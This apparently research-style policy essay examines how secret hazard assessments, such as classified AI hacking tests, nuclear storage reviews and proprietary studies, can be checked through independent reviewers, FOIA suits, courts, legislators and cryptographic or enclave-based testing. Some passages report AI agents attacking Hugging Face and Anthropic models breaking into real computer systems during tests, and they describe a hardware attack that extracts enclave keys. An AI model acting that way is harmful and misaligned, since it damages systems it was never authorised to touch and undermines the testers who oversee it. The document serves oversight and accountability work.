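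Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These private organisations, often attached to universities or nonprofits, do long-term technical work for the government. Her examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, a federal programme in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before agencies approve them.

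The proposal would deal with one conflict of interest better than METR's arrangement does, since no AI company would choose or pay the assessor. But the centres depend on government agencies. Most of Liu's candidates work for the Defense Department, and the NSA, which is part of that department, sponsors one of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor from that centre might report a scoring error but hesitate to tell its sponsor that the whole test measures the wrong thing. A centre that mainly serves another department, such as one of the Energy Department's laboratories, would risk less by saying so.

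Liu's assessors would also need a way to make the NSA respond. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* shows how little good advice can achieve without one. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington and seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models days before they went offline. Yet its evaluations apparently had little influence on the export ban, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. No one in the government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. The White House had also removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer.

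Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer it has more influence, helped by almost six times the funding and close links to other parts of government. Documents that OpenAI and Anthropic have published with new models list vulnerabilities the institute found. An expert body can therefore have some effect by finding specific faults that a company wants to fix. This works less well when a reviewer concludes that an agency should withdraw a decision.

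### Finding enough qualified people

Few people understand both AI and hacking well enough to judge such a test, and many of them work for AI companies, security agencies or their contractors. Excluding everyone with a past connection to the company or the agency might leave almost nobody. A more realistic rule would bar reviewers who own shares in the company or hope to work for the agency next, and would require the remaining reviewers' weaker connections to be published.

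The shortage matters less for narrow questions. One expert can check a sample of 20 scored tasks fairly quickly, but a broad investigation takes far more work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mint Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they had 1.2 million cache entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review. The AI agents they used to help with the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were too confident. AI may help a small team search a large file, but people still have to check what it finds.

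The investigators reached some of their major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. Reviewers who see only a prepared report can test its logic but may never learn what it omits. They need the original records, the ability to rerun tests, and access to staff who are free to answer questions. In the NSA's case, the records would include the tasks and every recorded attempt, since a summary of the scores would not reveal a faulty scoring program.

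Preparing records for an outside reviewer can reveal mistakes before the reviewer reads them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and had found three. In August 2026, while assembling files that METR had requested, it noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed and METR's reviewers had not yet read. They contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

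### Appointing reviewers who can disagree

A security agency can keep a critic out of a review by refusing clearance. In *Department of the Navy v Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the decision belongs to the executive branch. An agency may have a good reason to refuse someone, such as debts to a foreign government, but it may also prefer experts who won't cause trouble. It has even more power over a reviewer if it can withdraw clearance during the review.

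One way to limit this power is to clear a list of experts before anyone knows which cases they will handle. The affected company or a court could then choose from the list, much as people in British closed hearings choose their special advocates. The agency could still object to a particular expert, but it would have to give its reasons to a judge. Reviewers should also serve fixed terms, and the law should state that officials can't remove them because of their findings. The privacy board's members had fixed terms without that explicit protection, so after losing their jobs they had to argue in court about whether they were protected.

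Reviewers who are independent of the agency may still all miss the same faults. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a fault. If those chances are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one reviewer will find it. If the reviewers trained together and always miss the same faults, the chance stays at 60%. Security experts may all assume that a high test score means a dangerous model, just as virologists may all tend to overestimate the benefits of their research.

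Giving reviewers opposing jobs would partly solve this problem. For the blocked AI model, one reviewer could make the strongest case that the regulator exaggerated the danger, while another looked for dangers the regulator missed, which the company has no reason to point out. Both should be able to call their own witnesses. If the biosecurity board had worked this way in March 2012, someone would have been responsible for finding speakers against publication, and Osterholm would have had less reason to suspect the agenda.

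Opposing reviewers may end up disagreeing, and an agency will be tempted to publish a single agreed conclusion. Reviewers therefore need the right to publish both their conclusion and any dissent within a fixed time. Someone other than the agency under review should settle disputes about redactions, and the agency should have to answer the findings in writing. If it doesn't have to answer, a reviewer can only offer informed comment, as CAISI did during the export ban.

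A published dissent can be short. For the 200-task test, it might read: "Two of us accept the score. The third believes that about 30 successes are unreliable and that a rerun could bring the model below the limit." An attacker would learn nothing useful from those sentences, but the developer would know to ask a court to order the rerun.

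## How can the public challenge a hazard assessment it may not read?

A developer whose project is blocked can read a reviewer's dissent and use it to challenge the decision in court. The people exposed to the hazard usually can't do this, and they may want to argue that the decision was too lenient.

Suppose the invented regulator tests a second AI model, which solves 96 of the 200 secret hacking tasks. That is 48%, just under the limit, so the regulator allows the model's release. If the tasks are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 55%, so the model's true success rate could easily be over the limit. The developer won't point this out, and a hospital that attackers might target receives no notice, score or gist.

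The disclosure rulings in Europe and America protect people whose liberty, livelihood or property the state has restricted. In the hospital's case, the state has restricted none of these and has only let someone else create a risk.

To sue in an American federal court, the hospital would also need standing, which means a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and a court could put right. Secrecy can make standing impossible to prove. In Clapper v Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was intercepting their calls to foreign contacts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because they couldn't prove the interception, even though the government kept its targets secret. In August 2026 the court also dismissed a suit by several states over directives on postal ballots. *SCOTUS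 tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026) quotes the court's reason, that the disputed sections required and forbade nothing "of anyone outside the executive branch". The order that created the classified AI test also consists mostly of instructions to officials, so a court might dismiss the hospital's challenge for the same reason.

Courts do not usually appoint a special advocate for the general public. People outside the regulated company mostly have to rely on laws that give rights to everyone, such as environmental review and freedom of information laws.

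### The weapons store in Hawaii

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. They must publish it unless the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets them withhold it. In the late 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered magazines at West Loch, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The magazines could hold nuclear weapons, but Navy rules forbade officials to confirm or deny that they did. The Navy wrote no impact statement because its brief assessment had found no significant effect. Catholic Action of Hawaii and other objectors sued, saying the Navy had ignored the added risk of a nuclear accident so close to three air facilities.

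The federal appeals court tried to protect both the secret and the residents. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Catholic Action of Haw./Peace Educ. Project v. Brown* (1980), it told the Navy to disclose the environmental consequences without revealing classified information. The Navy could describe what would happen if it kept nuclear weapons at West Loch without saying whether it did.

The Supreme Court reversed this ruling in Weinberger v Catholic Action of Hawaii (1981). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that NEPA has two aims, to make officials consider the environment and to inform the public, and that secrecy excuses them only from the second. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it had to consider the consequences in a document, even if no outsider would read it. But building a store that could hold such weapons did not amount to proposing to put them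 there, and no court could find out whether the Navy had done so. Whether it had obeyed the law was therefore "beyond judicial scrutiny". Rehnquist also objected that the appeals court had invented a kind of document that Congress had not required.

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but stressed that the Navy must still release any unclassified material it could separate from the rest, for example by moving the classified material into an annex.

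Rehnquist's reading of the statute is defensible, but it meant that only the Navy, and not residents, could check whether the Navy had met its legal duty. The appeals court had distinguished the secret from the hazard. The presence of warheads was classified, but the effects of an aircraft hitting a magazine full of them could be worked out whether or not there were any. The Navy had itself written a general study of storage hazards that named no site. Within seven months, a trial judge in California had applied the Supreme Court's ruling to another naval weapons store, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982) records.

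### The fuel casks at Diablo Canyon

Residents near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California got further, partly because the project itself was public. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, wanted to store used fuel there in steel and concrete casks. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to include a terrorist attack in its environmental review. The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too "remote and speculative" to consider and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss security.

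In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), Judge Sidney Thomas held for the Ninth Circuit that security might justify changes to the NRC's review but did not excuse the agency from doing one. He reasoned that residents could still supply information even if they could not receive secret information.

The NRC's staff published a revised assessment in 2007. They considered attacks they judged plausible, including a large aircraft hitting the casks and a ground assault. They calculated that the nearest resident, about a mile and a half away, would receive less than 5 rem of radiation, the annual US limit for a nuclear worker.

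The residents thought the staff had chosen the wrong attacks. Their expert described attackers setting fire to the metal cladding around the fuel and contaminating a wide area, and the residents inferred from the staff's low dose estimate that this scenario had been left out. The choice of attack matters a great deal because, in the kind of model the staff used, ten times as much escaping material gives ten times the dose. But the staff kept the attack scenarios and the amounts released secret. The residents disputed whether the computer model suited the local terrain, but they could not examine the amounts released, which affected the result most.

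They therefore asked for a closed hearing in which their representatives could see the protected studies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused and gave its reasons in a *Memorandum and Order* (2008). It said that the range of imaginable attacks is almost limitless, and that a hearing on them would have to reveal threat assessments and security arrangements. The NRC staff had already published a list of their documents, with the legal ground for withholding each item they kept secret. The staff also said that they knew about the fire scenario and that it did not change their finding. The commissioners had read the secret material and were satisfied. The NRC had held closed hearings in a few earlier cases, but those concerned whether a plant met its security requirements, which nobody disputed here.

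Part of this argument is strong, because a study of the best ways to attack a fuel store is plainly hazard information and each additional reader increases the chance of a leak. But the staff also argued that, since the scenarios were secret, the residents' suspicion that the staff had ignored serious ones was "factually unsupported". On that reasoning, the secrecy of the evidence counts against anyone who is not allowed to see it. And when the commissioners read the studies, nobody present had the job of pressing the residents' objection. One commissioner, Gregory Jaczko, dissented.

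On appeal, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace argued that a closed hearing would let the group take part while protecting secret information. Thomas (2011) ruled against the group in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. No statute required a closed hearing, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could decide whether to hold one, even if the group's lawyer and expert had the required security clearances. Thomas doubted that it was impracticable to consider other attacks, since the NRC has ways of narrowing a dispute, but he accepted the agency's judgment about the risk of disclosure. The group had not contested the NRC's use of the FOIA exemptions, so the court assumed that every document was properly secret.

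The residents' first victory has also had limited reach. In 2009 another appeals court, covering New Jersey, held that the NRC need not consider terrorism in its environmental reviews. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, records a later Ninth Circuit case about a high-containment biology laboratory at Livermore. The Energy Department had assessed the effects of a terrorist attack there, and the judges held that it had taken the "hard look" the law requires.

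### Reading rooms for chemical plants

Congress let people read the most sensitive pages of chemical plants' risk plans but not copy them. Under a 1990 law, plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must file these plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan includes a worst-case scenario, with the distance a toxic cloud could travel and the number of people living within that distance. The EPA intended to put the plans on the internet in 1999, but the FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could use a national database to rank targets by likely deaths. Environmental groups replied that neighbours needed the figures and that publicity would push companies towards safer chemicals.

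In August 1999 Congress blocked release of the scenarios for a year while officials weighed these arguments. The rules that followed in 2000 kept the distances and population figures off the internet but put paper copies in at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors must show identification and sign in, and they may take notes but not photocopies. Each month they can look up ten plants anywhere in the country, as well as those near their home or work. The EPA also agreed to tell people whether a worst-case accident might reach a particular address.

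Limiting access through reading rooms works because a neighbour wants information about only one or two plants, while an attacker choosing among targets wants to compare them all. There are roughly 12,000 plants, so one person reading about ten a month would need 100 years. The protection isn't perfect, since 100 volunteers could finish in a year, and an attacker who has already picked a town needs only one visit. The limits also affect legitimate users. Someone who lives hours from a reading room may never go, and researchers can't easily find out which industries are improving.

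There is little public evidence of how many people use the reading rooms. The less sensitive parts of the plans were supposed to stay public, but the EPA took even those off its website after the attacks of September 2001. It put much of that information back online in 2024 and withdrew it again in 2025, leaving people to file requests or visit a reading room.

Officials can sometimes remove the hazard, and with it the need for secrecy. Washington's main sewage works, Blue Plains, stopped using chlorine gas within months of the 2001 attacks and switched to a form of bleach, which can't drift across a city as a toxic cloud.

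A reading room would suit a short policy document much better than working attack code, which would not be safe there because a visitor might need to remember only a few lines. In August 2026 the White House in effect gave AI companies, but not the public, a reading room when it showed the companies its framework for reviewing new models and forbade them to copy it.

### How a freedom-of-information suit tests a secret

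FOIA lets anyone ask a US agency for a record without giving a reason, and a refusal is enough injury for the requester to sue. The agency must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if sued, it must justify the exemption in court. Exemption 1 covers properly classified material, Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal advice and other privileged communications.

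A requester can't say much about a document only the agency has read. Since Vaughn v Rosen (1973), courts have therefore made agencies produce a "Vaughn index", which lists each withheld record with the exemption claimed and the reason for it. The agency must also release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. If the index is vague or hard to believe, the judge can read the records in private.

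Judges did not always have that power over classified records. Representative Patsy Mink of Hawaii and other members of Congress sued for reports on an underground nuclear test in Alaska, and in EPA v Mink (1973) the Supreme Court held that judges could not inspect such records to check whether the secrecy was justified. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Gerald Ford's veto. Judges still give substantial weight to officials' predictions of harm and rarely order the release of classified material, though they have been more willing to do so with unclassified policies. In 2013 Judge Ellen Huvelle privately read a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely but would not publish. She ordered them to release it and criticised government by "secret law".

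A FOIA suit can be slow. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Education Department. The judge in a FOIA suit also decides only whether the public may read a record. A judge who orders the release of a flawed hazard assessment cannot correct it in that case, though readers may then find a reason to bring another suit.

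### The suit over the AI framework

On 7 August 2026 the campaign group Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director. The group first asked for the full text of the framework (*Freedom of Information Act Request*, 2026). It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, and it asked the same questions about Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse through which AI companies help to find and fix software flaws. The group sued on 1 September.

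Protect Democracy argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the framework appeared to be unclassified, judging by the president's June order and a White House official's remark in August. It asked the court to set a 30 September deadline. Congress was then debating whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which Gold Eagle depends, and California legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Arthur Rothrock, who runs Legion LegalTech, the company that had sued over the ban on Fable 5, supported the group in his *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

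The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. But on 30 October the cyber director's office, replying for all four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The office said it could not separate out anything to release, and it sent an index with its letter.

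| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed | What a judge could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | Who classified it, and when? Which passages would cause harm? |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 | Did officials later adopt this reasoning as their settled position? |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved "trusted partners", 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | Could officials release the number and type of partners without their names? |

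The government's case is strongest for withholding the partners' names. It says the names come from confidential customer lists, which companies normally protect for commercial reasons. The names would also be useful to thieves who wanted an unreleased model, because they show which organisations had a copy or an account.

The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. In the letter, officials claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That may be true of the passages about how the government stores the models, but it is unlikely to be true of all seven pages, because the June order had already disclosed some of the scheme's main terms. The claim of classification is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. US rules let officials classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under a senior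 official's direction. A judge could ask whether officials followed these rules here and what had changed.

It is also doubtful that the other exemptions apply. The 2015 Act protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, and a policy that officials wrote themselves doesn't obviously qualify. Exemption 5 mainly protects advice that officials receive before they decide, but the White House had called this text final. The government can reply that the privilege for presidential communications also covers some final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed his own request. He told The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026) that the cyber director's office and the agencies that carry out the framework have no executive privilege. Officials also showed the text to companies,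 which makes it harder to defend as a private communication.

The public learned something from the index of records even though officials refused the request completely. The first message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished the rules. The only record they identified as covering the scheme's legal authority is a draft from before the president signed the order. The index also lists nothing described as Gold Eagle's terms of participation, so Protect Democracy can ask whether officials searched properly.

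Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. If the group wins, the public may learn which models the framework covers and what companies agree to, but not how any model scored. The hospital could then argue that the rule was too weak, but it still could not argue that officials had applied it wrongly.

### Legislators who can read the file

Members of Congress can ask for information a court won't release, and they represent people on both sides of a hazard decision. On 3 August 2026 five Democratic senators wrote to the officials responsible for the AI restrictions, requesting a public answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They asked what the standard was for calling a model a national security risk, whether independent experts could help with the testing, and how a company could rebut a finding, but not how a hospital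 or a bank could rebut one.

Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from left and right made a similar request in September. Officials were free to ignore both letters. A committee can issue a subpoena or threaten an agency's budget, but the majority party controls it and may not want to embarrass a president of its own party.

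Legislators who see secret information may not understand it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a briefing on a secret surveillance programme that he was not allowed to discuss with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not fully evaluate the programme. A senator who had to judge a radiation model or a hacking test alone would have the same difficulty.

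Legislators who see secret information can't easily tell voters what they have learned. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted its surveillance powers, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. In 2013 he publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but did not correct it in public. Most people learned the truth only three months later, from Edward Snowden's leaks.

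The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. Colleagues can still discipline members who reveal secrets this way, and those members may lose access to later secrets. The Senate can also vote to publish classified information over the president's objection, though it apparently never has.

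Congress has done better when a committee had its own investigators and a majority that wanted answers. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee spent years examining more than six million pages of records on the CIA's interrogation of prisoners. In 2014, after a long argument with the CIA and the White House over redactions, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The full report, which runs to more than 6,000 pages, remains classified. The public got a detailed account of what the CIA had done and what it had told its overseers, but only years after the interrogations had ended.

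Legislators can also help without seeing or repeating any secret. Thomas ruled against the Diablo Canyon residents because no statute gave them a closed hearing. Congress could pass such a statute, and could let people who live with a hazard nominate a cleared expert to examine the secret scenarios, put their objections to the agency's staff and require a written answer.

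## What can be checked when the secret belongs to a company?

The studies that the Diablo Canyon residents could not read were the government's, but much of the evidence about dangerous products belongs to companies. Pesticide makers pay for the toxicity studies that regulators read, and AI developers run many of the tests on their own models.

Disclosing a company's secret mainly harms the company, because a competitor may copy the product or avoid paying for its own study. A court can limit that harm by letting a few named people read the material and punishing anyone who repeats it. It can also award damages after a leak, though damages would be little use if terrorists had obtained a plan of attack. The secret is usually kept from rivals, customers or members of the public, and only the rivals have an obvious reason to misuse it.

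The company often knows more than the regulator. A security agency can consult its own intelligence file, but officials who rely on a company's data may be no better able to check it than the public is. The company then has the best evidence and a reason to hide the unwelcome parts. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that firms can obstruct the EU's AI rules by claiming that basic functions of their systems are proprietary.

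Judges can test a company's claim that information is a trade secret without knowing about espionage. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it isn't generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

### The rabbit studies

In April 2014 Anthony Tweedale asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for two unpublished studies of glyphosate, one of the EU's most widely used weedkillers. In the studies, laboratories had given high doses to pregnant rabbits. The highest dose without observed harm was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Official assessors divided this by a safety factor of 100 to get 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk.

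EFSA refused at first. In 2017 it released the data and findings but withheld the methods and the laboratories' statements that they had followed good practice. It said the figures were enough for anyone to reproduce its assessment, and that the rest would reveal the owners' scientific know-how. But a critic who has only the results can do little more than repeat the arithmetic, and needs the methods to judge whether the experiment could have detected harm.

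In *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019), the EU General Court annulled EFSA's refusal to disclose studies of glyphosate. EU institutions normally weigh a company's commercial interests against the public interest in disclosure. But if the information "relates to emissions into the environment", they must presume that the public interest is stronger and can't refuse on commercial grounds. EFSA argued that the studies measured glyphosate's dangerous properties, not its emissions. The judges answered that farmers release glyphosate deliberately and that residues are already present in plants, water and food. They reasoned that people must be able to check whether officials correctly assessed those emissions, including their effects.

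The court ruled the same way that day for four members of the European Parliament. They had asked for the methods and results of 12 unpublished studies, as Burchi explains in *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information* (2019).

Tweedale won nearly five years after his request and 15 months after the EU renewed glyphosate's approval. Publishing studies before a decision would help critics more. FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019) reported that the European Parliament was about to adopt a reform that would make EFSA disclose its data systematically.

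The emissions rule would not cover a test of an AI model's hacking ability. Legislators could write a similar rule for safety tests, but they would need an exception for dangerous details, because the record of a hacking test may contain an attack that works. Toxicity tests don't raise this problem, since knowing how a laboratory dosed its rabbits doesn't help anyone poison people.

### A credit score and a judge

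An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because it would not be intelligible, but telling her how different personal details would have changed the result might be enough.

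If a company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

Under the ruling, a company can't excuse itself simply by declaring something secret. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI. The company would have to justify its claim of secrecy, and an authority would decide on it, disclose as much as possible and record its reasons for later review.

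An authority that studies the formula without CK may miss something she would notice. EU law partly deals with this by giving her a separate right to see the data about herself. She could spot a wrong address even if she never saw the formula. She would find it much harder to tell whether the company had treated her like everyone else. To check that, an expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK would need a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after her own.

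### Teachers and a secret formula

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many teachers using scores from a software company, SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. SAS kept its code and methods secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

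Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas held in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. A score could be wrong because someone had entered the wrong data or because the code had a bug. The school district would not correct one teacher's score promptly, because it would have to pay SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. The teachers' expert saw much more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

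Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after failing drug tests. The controllers could have proved a mistake only with the laboratory's urine samples, which no longer existed by the time of the hearing. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director.

Smith did not order SAS to reveal anything. If a public agency can't use a secret formula fairly, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. British judges gave the Home Secretary a similar choice over control orders. Smith's opinion only let the teachers' claim go forward, but the district then settled. The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

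Houston could abandon the scores fairly safely because it also had classroom observations. A regulator with only one test for a dangerous product would take a greater risk by abandoning that test.

### Letting a few people look

A court can often let a few people examine the secret instead of choosing between full disclosure and none. In *Brown Bag Software v Symantec* (1992), an American appeals court approved an order that stopped a software company's in-house lawyer from reading its competitors' trade secrets but let an independent consultant study them. The lawyer also advised his employer on contracts and marketing, and could hardly have ignored what he had read when doing so.

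The EU has a comparable rule for lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quoted in CK's case. A judge may limit who can read a document, but must allow at least one person from each side to read it, as well as the lawyers. Everyone who reads it must keep it secret, even after the case ends. This is much better for the party that doesn't hold the secret than a closed material procedure, because its own lawyer can read the evidence and discuss it with someone who knows the business.

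Limited disclosure helps only someone who already has a court case and can pay an expert. A hospital worried about an AI model on the market usually has no case in which to request disclosure.

### Redactions in California

Developers publish most AI safety documents without a lawsuit, so they are the first to decide what to remove. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) that the law would help build public trust while encouraging innovation.

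The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds. With each new frontier model, the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

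The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions and find that a redaction justified as a trade secret hid only an embarrassing result. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

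However, nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction, and readers have no procedure for contesting one. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation. A developer might write "test results removed for cybersecurity". Readers would then know what kind of material is missing, but not whether it would change their opinion of the model. In its reviews of AI companies, METR sometimes states whether hidden material affected its conclusions. Requiring developers to do the same would improve the law, though readers would still have to trust the developers' statements.

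Some information goes only to officials. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that officials may pass the reports to legislators and other agencies after considering trade secrets and security. From 2027 the public will get an annual report that covers the incidents in aggregate, without names.

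### Confidentiality under the EU's AI Act

According to Margoni and King, EU regulators can demand technical documentation for general-purpose AI models, companies that build on a model receive the information they need to comply with the law, and the public gets a summary of the training data. They criticise the European Commission's template for that summary because it relies on general descriptions and leaves too many choices to developers. The summary also isn't meant to report tests of dangerous abilities, so Californians are entitled to more information about those tests than the EU public is.

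The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Officials and anyone else who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk and use their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the chance of a leak, but it could leave a later challenger in the same position as the air traffic controllers, which is less likely under California's five-year rule.

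The Commission's AI Office can test a general-purpose model itself. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test it, and can request access to the source code. These powers make the Commission less dependent on the developer's account.

A new article covers investigations of AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. The company under investigation can see the file on terms it negotiates with the office, and the office sets the terms if they cannot agree. The company cannot see confidential information or the authorities' internal documents, but the office may disclose whatever it needs to prove a violation. Members of the public may complain to a national authority, but only the company has this right to see the file.

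### Fixing the test in advance

Some technical methods let people check a test without reading it. The simplest is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents nobody can read early or change. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that public bodies use commitments to show that they had settled their rules before applying them.

The invented regulator with 200 secret hacking tasks could use one in this way:

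1. It puts each task in a file with its scoring instructions and a long random number, so that nobody can identify the contents by guessing.
2. It runs each file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string.
3. It combines the strings in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string is left. It publishes that string, along with the 50% limit, before testing any model.
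4. In a dispute, it shows a reviewer one task, its random number and eight of the intermediate strings. The reviewer repeats the calculation and checks that it ends in the published string.

The reviewer then knows that the regulator did not change that task after seeing the score, and the other 199 tasks stay secret. The developer can publish a commitment to its model in the same way, which would settle a dispute about which version the regulator tested.

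The calculation takes seconds on an ordinary computer. A commitment doesn't improve a bad task, however. A dishonest regulator could also commit to ten sets of tasks and later reveal the one that gave the result it wanted, so it should have to register a single commitment for each test.

### Running the test in a sealed machine

The developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the regulator doesn't want the developer to see the tasks. A secure enclave may satisfy both. It is a protected part of a computer that even the owner isn't supposed to be able to read.

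The two sides first agree on a program that gives the tasks to the model, marks its answers and releases only the score. The enclave loads the program, and the chip produces a hash of it, signed with a key from the manufacturer. Each side checks that the hash matches the agreed program. Once both have confirmed the match, the developer sends the encrypted model and the regulator sends the encrypted tasks. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test, signs the score and erases the rest.

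OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and public biology questions in place of real secrets. Protecting a larger model need not slow it much. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested the enclave mode of Nvidia's H100 chip on models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Typical requests took less than 7% longer, and the largest model hardly slowed down.

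Security is a bigger problem than speed. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from current enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The developer or the regulator would have that access if it hosted the test, so a third party should keep the machine. Hacking tasks also need simulated networks for the model to attack, which would make the agreed program much longer than one for a multiple-choice test. A reviewer could then more easily miss a hidden way for information to leak.

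### Proving a result without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak designed a physical version for nuclear disarmament. An inspector needs to know that an object awaiting destruction is a real warhead, but an image of its interior would reveal the design.

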